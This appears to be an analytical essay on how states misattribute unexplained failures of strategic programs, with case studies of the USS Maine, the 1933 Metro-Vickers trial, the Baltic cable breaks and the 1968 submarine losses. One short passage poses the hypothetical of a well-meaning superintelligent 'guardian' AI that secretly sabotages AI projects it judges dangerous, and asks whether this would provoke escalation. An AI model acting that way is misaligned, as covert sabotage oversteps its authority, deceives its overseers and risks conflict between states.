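# Escalation risk when rival states misattribute unexplained failures of strategic programs

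## What a state can infer when a key program fails for no known reason

A strategic program is a project that a state considers vital to its security or power, such as a ballistic missile, a uranium enrichment plant, a spy satellite, or a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its day). Such programs fail fairly often, and occasionally nobody knows why. The state may have to respond before it finds the cause. If it guesses wrong, it may punish the wrong people at home or accuse a rival state of something it didn't do. The rival, knowing that it is innocent, may well see the accusation as a pretext and prepare for worse. Escalation is any step that raises the level of a conflict, from an accusation up to armed force. Misattribution, which means blaming the wrong cause or the wrong party, can start an escalation between two states even when neither has attacked the other.

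The cause of a satellite failure is hard to establish because nobody can inspect the wreck. The Russian astrophysicist Vitaly Adushkin warned in 2016 that a collision with space debris "may provoke political or even armed conflict", The Independent reported, since the owner of a destroyed satellite would struggle to determine the cause quickly. *How space junk could lead to war*, in The Week, summarized his view that a military satellite that suddenly goes dead has either hit an unregistered piece of debris or been attacked. This leaves out a defect in the satellite itself, so an owner who considers only those two causes is more likely to blame someone. Ten years later, the Russian spy satellite Luch/Olymp broke up in a region of orbit that gets little active tracking, and Small Wars Journal (2026) listed greater attribution and escalation risks among the consequences.

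### Four explanations, and what favors each

Leaders can attribute an unexplained failure to an accident or design flaw, incompetence, sabotage by an insider, or sabotage by a foreign state.

Base rates, meaning how often something happens in general, favor accidents and flaws over sabotage. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) notes that most countries that set out to build nuclear weapons never got them, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of keeping politicians behind a long scientific effort. Base rates can also give a program's owners reason for suspicion, if they have measured the normal failure rate and see it exceeded. Centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, fail in normal operation at rates of up to 10 percent by some estimates. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) reports that from around 2008 those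 at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were failing at perhaps more than 20 percent. The excess was good evidence of a problem beyond ordinary wear, but much weaker evidence of what the problem was, because a batch of bad parts could also have doubled the rate.

Incompetence mostly fits the same facts as a design flaw, and leaders who blame it are probably influenced more by their existing opinion of their engineers than by the wreckage. The engineers have good reason to prefer foreign sabotage as an explanation, since it clears everyone at home, and the politicians above them prefer it for the same reason. After a train derailed in India in 2016 and killed 151 people, the railway minister alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed by Pakistan. Forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, Rovner and colleagues write, and investigators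 never filed charges. A claim of sabotage from a program's own staff is therefore weak evidence, but it should count for something because the staff also know best how the machine normally behaves.

Leaders who have lost patience with their engineers may begin to doubt their loyalty as well as their skill. Vićić and colleagues describe this shift, with paranoia in the ruling circle as one possible result. Suspecting an insider is still reasonable. Patricia Blocksome, writing in Horn, Kiras and Spencer's *The (In)visible Hand* (2021), a Canadian special forces volume, observes that sabotage commonly requires technical experts, and that an intelligence agency would probably rather have a local recruit with access carry out the physical act than use its own officers. But catching an insider may not show whether a foreign state was involved. He may have a grudge, be paid from abroad, or wrongly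 believe that he has foreign backing. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards under the delusion that the American envoy in Paris and the Continental Congress fully supported him. Rovner and colleagues recount that panicked officers were convinced they faced a much larger and better-directed gang.

Recent hostility is the main reason to suspect foreign sabotage, and this reasoning is sound up to a point. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a formal model of a state that cannot be sure who attacked it. In the model, a rational victim considers both the technical evidence and how aggressive it expects each adversary to be. A state that was sabotaged last year has good reason to consider sabotage a more likely cause of a failure this year.

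Some of the tendency to suspect a foreign culprit has no such justification. Heuer (1999) discusses the biases behind it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, he argues that people find causes in random events. During the Second World War, for example, Londoners had theories about the pattern of German bombing and chose where to live by them, but a postwar examination found that the pattern of hits was close to random. Heuer also argues that people see central direction in other governments' blunders and coincidences, and overrate their own importance as the target of what others do. They expect a large effect to have a large cause, which can make a faulty valve seem an inadequate explanation for a ruined missile test. Heuer did not think that most intelligence analysts were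 especially prone to conspiracy theories, but he thought that the bias affected them in many small ways.

Heuer also warns against the opposite mistake in the same book. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he separates a hypothesis that lacks evidence from one that the evidence contradicts. His example of a hypothesis that analysts reject too early for lack of evidence is deception, because a well-planned deception should leave none. The same is true of good sabotage. If an inquiry finds no trace of a saboteur, sabotage becomes less likely only to the extent that the inquiry would have found one, and with a skilled foreign service that reduction may be small. Even people who reason well therefore come to suspect a foreign state easily and have trouble dropping the suspicion.

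### Hidden acts, hidden actors and three ways of being wrong

Covert sabotage hides who did it, while clandestine sabotage hides that anyone did anything. Official American usage is similar. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) describes covert operations as ones that conceal the sponsor's identity or let the sponsor plausibly deny its part, and clandestine operations as ones that conceal the activity. A state hit by clandestine sabotage sees, at most, a machine that does not work, whereas a state hit by covert sabotage knows it has an enemy and has to work out which one.

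Sabotage tends to combine a clandestine intrusion with visible damage. Rovner and colleagues point out that defenders would stop the intrusion if they detected it, and that sabotage would be pointless if the damage never showed. The program's owners see the damage, but whether they recognize it as deliberate depends on how well the saboteur has disguised it as an ordinary failure.

A case that came to light in 2026 shows how well sabotage can be disguised as a design failure. Researchers at the security firm Symantec worked out the purpose of Fast16, malicious software from 2005, and Kim Zetter reported their findings in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The software fed false readings to engineers simulating nuclear detonations, most likely in Iran, so that a design that may have been fine would appear to fail. It spread across the internal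 network, so an engineer who suspected the computer and ran the simulation on another one would have got the same bad result, making the design seem at fault. Outsiders don't know whether the victims ever found out.

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes a victim can make. A false alarm is seeing an attack where there was none, which includes blaming an enemy for an accident. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but its own Michigan branch had hired hackers to simulate such an attack. A detection failure is missing a real attack. Their example is Natanz, where the Iranians suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage while a computer worm was wrecking the centrifuges. Misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker for a real attack. In 1998 American investigators initially blamed Iraq for three teenagers'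 intrusions into military networks.

The kind of secrecy affects which mistake is likely. Misidentification is more likely after a covert act, because the victim knows there is a culprit and has to decide who it is, while detection failure is more likely after a clandestine act, which the victim may mistake for an accident. False alarms can happen without any sabotage, once a program's owners know that clandestine sabotage exists and can no longer assume a breakdown is accidental.

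Blocksome gives the usual reason for the secrecy, which is that a sponsor stays anonymous in peacetime to prevent or limit escalation. Anonymity works this way between the saboteur and the victim, but it does not protect a bystander whom the victim already distrusts.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a run of failures can change the beliefs of a state that reasons correctly. The state is testing a missile, and its leaders initially see a 5 percent chance that somebody is sabotaging it and a 95 percent chance that the design is sound and nobody is interfering. A sabotaged missile fails 90 percent of its tests, while a sound one fails 30 percent because of ordinary accidents. Under either explanation, the test results are independent of one another.

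To update with Bayes' theorem, a state multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance that it would have produced what happened, then divides by the sum of these products. After one failure, the product is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for sabotage and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for the sound design, so the probability of sabotage is 0.045 / 0.33, or about 14 percent. After three failures in a row, the products are 0.05 × 0.9³ = 0.036 and 0.95 × 0.3³ = 0.026, and the probability of sabotage is about 59 percent. Three failed tests can therefore make sabotage the leading explanation even when a state starts out thinking it unlikely and does the arithmetic correctly.

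The error is that the list omits the possibility of a bad design. Suppose the leaders split the 95 percent into a 20 percent chance that the design is flawed, in which case it fails 90 percent of the time on its own, and a 75 percent chance that it is sound.

| Explanation | At the start | Fails each test | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Short list* | | | | | |
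| Sabotage | 5% | 90% | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| Sound design | 95% | 30% | 86% | 68% | 41% |
| *Longer list* | | | | | |
| Sabotage | 5% | 90% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Flawed design | 20% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Sound design | 75% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The same three failures now leave the probability of sabotage at 18 percent and of the flaw at 72 percent. Sabotage and the flaw make failure equally likely, so their odds stay at one to four however many missiles blow up, and the probability of sabotage can never exceed 20 percent. The probability of foreign sabotage is lower than 18 percent, because that figure includes saboteurs with no foreign sponsor. A run of failures points to foreign sabotage only if the owners have ruled out design flaws.

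Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative odds of the explanations being considered. In his example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. He adds that an analyst who never considers the right explanation will not find it. For the missile, diagnostic evidence would be a finding that is more likely if the cause was a flaw than if it was sabotage, or the reverse, such as a fault that disappears when the engineers buy the part from another supplier or one that recurs in a design with a long record of success.

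Without such evidence, the starting probabilities determine how the state weighs sabotage against a flaw. Suppose the state has just caught a rival tampering with another project and starts at 20 percent for sabotage, 20 for a flaw and 60 for a sound design. After three failures, sabotage and a flaw each stand at about 47 percent. The missiles failed in the same way as in the earlier example, but the history is different. Two careful governments could therefore examine the same wreckage and reach quite different suspicions, so better investigation alone may not keep the peace.

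Expecting sabotage also changes how a state judges its own competence. Vićić and colleagues model a state that estimates its chance of success from its test results while a rival may be secretly making those results look worse. The more the state believes the rival can do this, the more it raises its estimate above what the tests show. Suppose sabotage would halve the apparent chance of success, and the state thinks sabotage is as likely as not. If its tests then show a 30 percent chance, the model's formula gives an estimate of 45 percent. This is, if anything, too low, because the formula doesn't update the state's suspicion after the low result. If all true chances of success were equally likely beforehand, the result should raise the probability of sabotage to two thirds and the estimate to 50 percent. A state that suspects a rival therefore has a reason to continue a program that may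 be failing without any sabotage. Vićić and colleagues conclude that states should be very cautious about letting others credit them with sabotage capabilities they lack.

### What the owners can do about it

In order of escalation, a state can respond with an internal inquiry, a purge, an accusation, sanctions, retaliation in kind, or force. The first two target the state's own people and don't require a foreign culprit. At Natanz, the failures led to recriminations and the firing of nuclear scientists. A purge can do harm if the cause is a design flaw, because it may remove the people best able to find it.

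To make an accusation or respond more strongly, the program's owners must decide who is responsible. They may impose diplomatic or economic sanctions. Poland, for example, closed the Russian consulate in Krakow in May 2025 after uncovering evidence that Russian intelligence was behind a fire at a Warsaw shopping center. They may also retaliate with sabotage of their own. States rarely use force in response to hidden interference, but in 2019 Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed hackers from the Palestinian group Hamas. According to Baliga and colleagues, this was apparently the first time a state had met a cyber threat with direct military force.

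A state that suspects sabotage does not always escalate as far as its suspicions would lead it to. Rovner and colleagues note that a victim may prefer to leave the saboteur some deniability, because this buys time to rebuild defenses quietly and because a public accusation can put pressure on reluctant leaders to act. They leave open whether sabotage tends to escalate conflicts or relieve tension. The answer must depend partly on whether the victim blames the right party, which it cannot do if nobody suspects the saboteur.

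Suppose a guardian, a hypothetical superintelligent AI that means well by humanity, secretly stopped every AI project it judged dangerous and left the owners with failures they could not explain. Would rival powers blame each other and begin to escalate? Could a guardian avoid that by announcing itself and claiming its acts?

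## Failures blamed on a foreign state: the USS Maine, Soviet power stations and the Baltic cables

Several states have had to explain an expensive failure while on bad terms with another country. American newspapers blamed Spain when the battleship USS Maine blew up in 1898, and nine weeks later the two countries were at war. In 1933 the Soviet secret police blamed British engineers for breakdowns at power stations, and Britain and the Soviet Union embargoed each other's goods until the summer. Politicians in northern Europe have blamed Russia for broken cables on the Baltic seabed, and their governments have responded with patrols, boardings and prosecutions. In all three cases the public evidence against the accused state was weak at the time of the accusation, so the strength of the evidence can't explain why only the Maine case ended in war.

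### The USS *Maine*

An explosion sank the USS *Maine* in Havana harbor on February 15, 1898, killing 266 of the crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans sided with the rebels. According to Fisher's *Destruction of the Maine (1898)* (2009), a review for the Law Library of Congress, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* reported two days later that "an Enemy's Infernal Machine" had split the ship in two. It also ran a drawing of wires leading from a mine to a Spanish fort.

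The US Navy's court of inquiry reached Havana four days after that headline. Its members were line officers, who command ships rather than design or repair them, and at first all were junior to the *Maine*'s captain, Charles Sigsbee. The Navy then put a more senior captain, William Sampson, in charge. The court hurried through the testimony of survivors and witnesses because war looked close, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*

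On March 21 the court found unanimously that a mine under the Maine had set off the forward magazines, where the ship stored its powder and shells. It relied mostly on a piece of the ship's bottom that was bent upward into an inverted V and stuck up four feet above the water. In findings reproduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the court also cleared the officers and crew of negligence and said it could not determine who was responsible.

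A Spanish inquiry concluded that the explosion on the Maine began inside the ship. Its investigators noted that nobody had found the cables needed to set off a mine electrically. The harbor had also been dead calm, so the ship was unlikely to have struck a contact mine. Spain had an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning was good, and some of the US Navy's own specialists agreed. Philip Alger, the Navy's leading ordnance expert, told a Washington newspaper within days that the damage looked like a magazine explosion. George Melville, its chief engineer, suspected the same, but the Navy's court of inquiry never asked him.

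The most likely trigger of the *Maine* explosion was a coal fire. Freshly broken coal reacts with oxygen and gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction if it can't escape. Damp soft coal of the kind the *Maine* carried is especially prone to this. A fire could smolder deep in the pile without setting off the alarm, and only a steel partition separated the coal from ammunition. Thirteen other American ships had fires of this kind between 1895 and 1898. Nineteen days before the explosion, an official board had warned the secretary of the navy that such a fire could set off a magazine. The court of inquiry answered that coal had never caught fire by itself aboard the *Maine*. This was a poor argument, because the whole fleet's record was available and a much better guide to the risk.

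Later inquiries have not settled the matter. In 1911 Army engineers built a watertight wall around the wreck, pumped out the water and photographed the hull. A new board again blamed a mine, because plates under a magazine had bent inward, but concluded that it had exploded in a different place. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* notes that technical experts disagreed with both boards. In the 1970s Admiral Hyman Rickover had historians and engineers re-examine the photographs and records, and he concluded in his 1976 book that the explosion was internal "without a doubt".

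In 1998, the National Geographic Society paid an engineering firm, Advanced Marine Enterprises, to model both explanations on a computer. The model showed that a bunker fire could have heated the nearest gunpowder enough to ignite it within four hours, and that a simple keg of black powder could have sunk the ship from outside if it lay in exactly the right spot. The firm leaned toward a mine because an internal blast should have pushed one section of plating outward. Rickover's experts and some of the firm's own analysts rejected this conclusion. A U.S. Navy overview notes that serious work still relies on the evidence and analysis of the 1898 court, the 1911 board and Rickover, so the dispute is largely about how to interpret the same bent plates.

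A coal fire still looks like the better explanation for the loss of the Maine. It requires only coal and powder that were certainly aboard, whereas a mine also requires somebody to lay it and a good deal of luck in placing it. No inquiry has found a trace of a mine or its wires. But the plating is hard to explain with a fire, and a mine has not been ruled out.

Even if a mine had sunk the *Maine*, that would not have proved Spain was responsible. Spanish officials worried in their correspondence that the Americans would blame them, and a government that fears war has little reason to mine a visiting battleship. Someone who wanted the United States to fight Spain would have had a much stronger motive. Escalation that a third party sets off between two states is called catalytic, and the *Maine* could in principle be an example, though nobody has identified a third party who sank it.

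The case that the explosion did much to bring about the war rests on timing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay* describes the demand for action as overwhelming once the court had reported, even though the court had avoided blaming the Spanish government. It dates serious mobilization from then. President William McKinley also avoided assigning blame, telling Congress on April 11 that the responsibility "remains to be fixed". Nine days later Congress demanded that Spain withdraw its forces from Cuba and directed him to use force. Its resolution described "abhorrent conditions" on the island as "culminating" in the destruction of the battleship.

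But Congress's demand that Spain leave Cuba is also the best evidence that the explosion served a case already being made. The demand addressed the earlier quarrel more directly than it addressed the loss of a ship. Rickover thought that quarrel had influenced the court of inquiry. In a passage that History Matters reprints, he doubted that an inquiry would have blamed a mine if the same damage had occurred in an American or friendly port, and he thought "the awareness that war was now inevitable" had guided the court more than technical considerations had. If he was right, the expectation of war contributed to the finding at least as much as the finding contributed to the war. The explosion probably had more effect on when the war began and how popular it was than on whether the two countries had a reason to fight. Spain lost Cuba, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in the peace treaty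 that December.

### Breakdowns at Soviet power stations

In 1933, Soviet accusers relied much less on physical evidence. On March 11 the OGPU, the Soviet secret police, began a wave of arrests over damaged equipment at power stations in Moscow, Chelyabinsk and other cities. It detained twenty-five Soviet engineers and contractors and six British employees of the Metropolitan-Vickers Company. According to Vessey's *Public Opinion in England Is Seriously Roused* (2026), the authorities regarded the British as the organizers and charged them with espionage, bribery and "wrecking", the Soviet term for industrial sabotage.

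The British ambassador protested against what he called a trumped-up accusation. According to an April 1933 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the Soviets replied that investigators had traced a series of unexpected breakdowns at the Moscow station to criminals who wanted to destroy it.

The breakdowns may well have been real, since new and complicated equipment often fails, but the trial was a poor way to find out why. It ran from April 12 to 19 and tried twelve Soviet citizens alongside the six Britons, according to the official transcript, State Law Publishing House's *The Case of N. P. Vitvitsky* (1933). Allan Monkhouse, who headed the company's Moscow office, and Leslie Thornton, its chief engineer, retracted their earlier depositions in open court. Thornton said he had signed under pressure when he was "tired and browbeaten", according to another report in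 Papers Past. Monkhouse shouted that the trial was a frame-up based on the evidence of terrorized Soviet engineers.

The Soviet leadership had domestic reasons to blame power station failures on foreign wreckers. It had staked much of its authority on rapid industrialization, so a station that failed because of haste or an unrealistic plan would have embarrassed the leaders. Blaming wreckers avoided that and probably also frightened other engineers out of complaining.

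Vessey lists similar earlier trials, including the Shakhty case in 1928 and that of the so-called Industrial Party in 1930. Vessey also describes the Metro-Vickers trial as a test case for the show trials of 1936 to 1938, in which Stalin destroyed his opponents within the Communist Party. Those later trials were held in the same hall, with the same presiding judge and lead prosecutor. The historian Robert Conquest, whom Vessey quotes, thought the Metro-Vickers trial completed a preliminary phase in which the regime learned to build a case on "false confessions extracted by terror".

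The arrests also suited Moscow by drawing British press attention away from the famine then under way in the Soviet Union. In the month before the trial ended, *The Times* of London gave whole columns to the engineers without once mentioning the disaster in agriculture, according to *metrovik trial*, a page on a website about the Welsh reporter Gareth Jones. This may have been luck, and foreign trade was a more likely motive for the arrests. Britain had given notice in October 1932 that it would end its trade agreement with the Soviet Union the following April, so the arrests gave Moscow six people to bargain with about a month before the deadline. Some historians trace the crisis mainly to trade, while historians of the terror usually treat it as a step toward the purges. Both could be right, even if Stalin did not believe in the wreckers.

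Britain, the accused state, was the first to escalate seriously. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote of a widespread feeling that the allegations were "grotesque and hysterical", and Britain prohibited imports of Soviet goods. In April, Papers Past's *Soviet Worried* noted that Britain was the largest buyer of Soviet products, which made the embargo a heavy blow. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* replied "They cannot frighten us", and the Soviet Union imposed a counter-embargo. The Western Mail (1933), a Welsh paper, warned that Britain's embargo would also hurt British shipping and the British businessmen whom Russia owed money, and would hasten a Russian default in Germany.

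British newspapers were as angry as American ones had been in 1898. Soviet sympathizers said at the time that the British government had orchestrated the outcry. Vessey argues that the press and public reacted spontaneously and the government responded afterward. He cites Vansittart's later remark to the Soviet ambassador that newspapers in both countries should be discreet about such incidents.

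The court sent Thornton and another engineer, William MacDonald, to prison. That summer the Soviet government released them, both embargoes ended, and negotiators resumed work on a new trade agreement, which they finished in February 1934. The chairman of Metro-Vickers said, "We shall be ready to work for Russia, and I hope we get orders."

A government that makes a false accusation it doesn't believe has not misattributed the failure. The accused state can't easily tell whether the accusation is sincere, and Britain would probably have been just as angry if Stalin had believed the charge. But sincerity affects how the dispute ends, because a government that is bargaining can drop the accusation once it gets something in return, while one that believes a rival is wrecking its power stations has reason to expect more sabotage.

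### Cables and pipelines in the Baltic

In October 2023 something broke the Balticconnector gas pipeline and telecommunication cables between Finland and Estonia. Finnish investigators found a trail more than 50 miles long on the seabed, recovered an anchor, and identified a ship that was missing one, the Hong Kong-registered *Newnew Polar Bear* (The Maritime Executive, *China Drops Criminal Charges Against Captain in Baltic Anchor Dragging Case*, 2026). In November 2024 a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, cut two data cables in Swedish waters. On Christmas Day that year the tanker *Eagle S*, carrying Russian oil, damaged five cables in the Gulf of Finland.

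Some politicians drew conclusions before the investigators did. Boris Pistorius, Germany's defense minister, called the November incident sabotage and said that "nobody believes that these cables were accidentally severed". The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, said that the Christmas incident was "definitely" linked to Russia. Both remarks appear in a January 2025 Washington Post report, reposted by New Kontinent.

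Their suspicion had some basis. European security officials were accusing Russia of using proxies for hundreds of arson attacks, rail disruptions and other small acts of sabotage. But many people had also blamed Russia for the 2022 bombing of the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which also lie in the Baltic, and by the time of the report the prevailing view was that a senior Ukrainian officer had carried it out.

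Most of that report, however, concerned a growing agreement among American and European security services, described by officials from three countries, that the ships had broken the cables by accident. Intercepted communications and other intelligence pointed to inexperienced crews on badly maintained vessels, and investigators had found no sign that Moscow had directed the crews. Pekka Toveri, a former head of Finnish military intelligence, rejected the conclusion because, he said, such operations are designed to be deniable. An expert at the research firm Janes called the chance of three accidental anchor drops in the region since 2023 "vanishingly small", but said that intent was extremely hard to prove.

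Toveri is right that missing proof doesn't clear a careful saboteur, but the services said they also had evidence against sabotage. Three dropped anchors would be a remarkable coincidence among well-kept ships, but less so in a sea full of the "shadow fleet", up to 1,000 aging ships that carry sanctioned Russian goods under flags of convenience. One Nordic official found conditions on the *Eagle S* even worse than he had expected. Sabotage would also have been risky for Russia, since a crackdown in the Baltic would threaten the oil trade that helps it pay for the war in Ukraine.

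Swedish prosecutors who investigated a broken cable to Latvia in early 2025 also concluded that the break was an accident. They linked it to the anchor of a ship called the *Vezhen* but blamed weather, faulty equipment and the crew's conduct, and released the ship that February, according to Savenko's *Приговор по делу Fitburg* (2026), on the Russian trade site Pronedra.

The *Eagle S* case shows that a choice between accident and sabotage can be too simple. The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case in October 2025 without deciding what the crew had intended. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the court treated the damage as an "incident of navigation" outside Finland's territorial waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves such incidents to the state where the ship is registered or the crew's home countries.

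*Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2026. The court accepted that the anchor's first drop could have been accidental. But the crew falsely told the Finnish authorities that both anchors were up, sailed on for hours and cut four more cables, and the court held that this part was not an accident. A crew could do this to hide a mistake, without orders from anyone. Martin also reports that officials in several countries were increasingly confident that the Baltic breaks were accidental and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The three officers have left Finland. The case may go to the Supreme Court, as *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (Suomenmaa, 2026) reported in October that an application for leave to appeal was under way.

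On December 31, 2025, the cargo ship *Fitburg*, sailing from Saint Petersburg, damaged two telecommunication cables in the Gulf of Finland. On November 5, 2026, the Helsinki District Court sentenced its Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and its Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months. These were the first convictions in any of the Baltic cases, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for “Intentional” Anchor Dragging* (2026).

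The court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked, and that someone had lowered the anchor after the Fitburg left port but before it left Russian waters. The ship then dragged the anchor for about 130 kilometers, and continued for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. The judges also found that the purpose was to do society as much damage as possible, and thought that only chance had limited the harm, the Finnish outlet Demokraatti reported in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026).

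The Finnish verdict seriously challenges the view from early 2025 that bad seamanship explained every incident, but it doesn't show that Russia ordered the damage. Prosecutors did not allege that the captain had ordered the anchor down, and the court did not try the question of who, if anyone, was behind the crew's actions. The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026) notes that the captain and boatswain both pleaded not guilty and that the verdict is open to appeal.

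The *Newnew Polar Bear* case ended two weeks later with no finding about the damage. Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the main charge against the captain, Wan Wenguo, because they could not locate key witnesses, and he was fined about 500 US dollars for two minor offenses. China had promised in October 2023 to help with the investigation. Mok (2026), in *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*, gives a repair cost of roughly €35 to 40 million and an interruption of six and a half months, and calls the outcome a convenient closure.

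The governments' response has stayed limited. NATO announced patrols by frigates, aircraft and naval drones in January 2025. Finnish police and coast guards boarded the *Eagle S* by helicopter, and Finland held a boarding drill in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Finland court convicts Fitburg captain and crew member over Baltic sea cable* (2026). The owners of the power cable that the *Eagle S* cut are seeking about €105 million from the ship's officers. Suspicion of Russia remains strong for reasons beyond the *Fitburg*. In September 2026, The Insider carried a Reuters report that NATO allies had disrupted Russian preparations to disable cables near Svalbard, in the Arctic.

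### Why the outcomes differed

| | *Maine*, 1898 | Metro-Vickers, 1933 | Baltic, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior hostility | Quarrel over Spanish rule in Cuba | Distrust of the Soviet state; expiring trade agreement | War in Ukraine; suspected Russian sabotage across Europe |
| Domestic use of the accusation | Newspapers and supporters of war | Cover for industrial failures; rehearsal for purges | Some political statements, little sign of a campaign |
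| Time for inquiry | Four weeks for the court, nine to war | A month from arrests to trial | Months to years |
| Outside check | Rival inquiries, no neutral one | None evident | Several countries' services and open courts, but not in every case |
| Main response | War | Embargo and counter-embargo | Patrols, boardings, prosecutions |

Prior hostility was present in all three cases, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed, though it helps explain which state was accused. The accusation's usefulness to the accuser explains more. In 1898, supporters of war over Cuba needed Spain to be guilty. In 1933, the Soviet leadership needed a saboteur to blame, and blaming a foreign one was also useful in trade. In 2024, European governments had little to gain at home from proving that Russia had cut a cable, because proof would have brought pressure to respond in a dangerous way.

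Taking time to gather evidence helped in the Baltic, partly because nobody had died and crews could repair the cables, so governments were under less pressure to respond at once. Waiting was much harder after the loss of the Maine, when delay could look like abandoning the 266 dead. The McKinley administration could still have taken longer, and a longer inquiry might have heard from Melville, but Congress would have made the same demand about Cuba.

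An outside check is valuable mainly when the accuser is sincere. Neutral engineers might have persuaded a doubtful Congress in 1898 that the coal bunkers deserved more attention. They would probably have done little for the defendants in Moscow, whose accusers controlled both the evidence and the verdict. In the Baltic, several governments could examine ship tracks, seabed trails and intercepted messages, and their services could correct the first impressions of one another and of their own politicians. Such checks require physical access, which may be impossible when a ship lies on the deep ocean floor, as two navies found after losing submarines in 1968. They also require cooperation from whoever holds the witnesses, which Finland and Estonia did not get in the *Newnew Polar Bear* case.

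Good investigation may explain less of the Baltic governments' patience than it seems to. Spain in 1898 was a weak opponent with colonies that the United States could take. Russia has nuclear weapons, and mistaken retaliation against it could be catastrophic, so governments had strong reason to prefer an explanation that let them avoid retaliating. That preference doesn't make the intelligence assessments wrong, but it is a bias in the opposite direction from the one that affected the *Maine* inquiry, and Toveri's complaint should be read with that bias in mind.

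## Two submarines lost in 1968, and each navy's suspicion of the other

In 1968 the Soviet Union and the United States each lost a submarine with its entire crew, and some people in each country came to believe that the other navy had sunk it. The submarines went down in water about two miles deep or more, which made their losses harder to investigate than the Baltic cable breaks, where investigators could follow drag marks along the seabed and recover an anchor.

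### What each navy knew about K-129

The Soviet submarine K-129 carried 98 men and three nuclear-armed missiles. It left the Kamchatka peninsula around March 1, 1968, for a patrol area in the North Pacific, and missed its scheduled radio checks. The Soviet Navy searched for about two months with ships, submarines and aircraft but found no trace, so its commanders did not know where, when or why the submarine had sunk.

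The Americans learned of K-129's loss from the Soviet search for it. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, they went back through recordings from an Air Force sensor network that listened for nuclear explosions and found the sounds of the submarine sinking around midnight on March 11. Analysts can locate the source of a sound from the small differences in when it reaches several underwater microphones. The US Navy submarine *Halibut* then photographed the wreck with a towed camera vehicle. In August 1974 the CIA raised the forward 38 feet of K-129 from a depth of 16,400 feet, using the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship it passed off as a seabed mining vessel backed by the billionaire Howard Hughes.

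The recordings are also the best evidence of why K-129 sank. Bruce Rule, a former acoustic analyst for US naval intelligence, thinks they captured two of the missiles firing inside their closed launch tubes until the fuel ran out. He writes in *Acoustics Has the Last Word* (2013) that the length of the burns and the interval between them match the missile's known characteristics. *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print* (Robarge, 2012) reviews a book and a film that reach the same conclusion and add that the exhaust would have burned into the hull and quickly killed the crew.

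The cause of the missile ignition is much less certain. Rule believes that three explosions inside the hull turned a practice launch into a real one. The Soviet Navy's own hypothesis was that the submarine slipped too deep while drawing in air through its snorkel and flooded, without any involvement of the missiles. The Russian journalist Mikhail Voznesensky collected twenty possible explanations. Missile ignition looks like the strongest because it accounts for timing details that flooding alone would not, but it depends on recordings that only the Americans had.

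### How suspicion fell on the *Swordfish*

The Pacific was already tense when K-129 disappeared. North Korea had seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* on January 23. The United States sent three aircraft carriers and several submarines toward Korea, and the Soviet Pacific Fleet went to full combat readiness. One of the submarines, the nuclear-powered *Swordfish*, left Hawaii on February 3. *Vindicating the USS Swordfish* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2019) reconstructs its voyage from logs, Navy briefing notes and the crew's memories.

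The *Swordfish* reached the American base at Yokosuka, Japan, on March 17 with a bent periscope. The next morning the *Asahi Shimbun* printed a photograph on its front page. The US command at Yokosuka told the paper that the submarine had probably hit flotsam or wreckage. When the submarine left nine days later, Reuters reported that it had come for rest and supplies.

In June a Soviet government commission on the loss of K-129 finished its work in Vladivostok. Its head, Leonid Smirnov, complained that it had not named a culprit and asked Admiral Nikolay Amel'ko, commander of the Pacific Fleet, who was responsible. Amel'ko said he did not know, and Smirnov told him the guilty had to be found. The fleet's intelligence chief then brought Amel'ko a Japanese newspaper report that the *Swordfish* had come back early with a broken periscope. Amel'ko said this left him "firmly convinced" that an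 American submarine had followed K-129 from its base and rammed it through "inaccurate maneuvering".

Smirnov had asked who was to blame when he should have asked what caused the loss, and an admiral under that pressure had reason to welcome the newspaper report. Still, the suspicion had some basis. American submarines did follow Soviet ones, and the one in the report had visibly hit something. The dates also allowed for a collision, since a submarine that struck K-129 around midnight on March 11 could have covered the roughly 2,000 miles to Yokosuka by the morning of March 17 at about 16 miles an hour.

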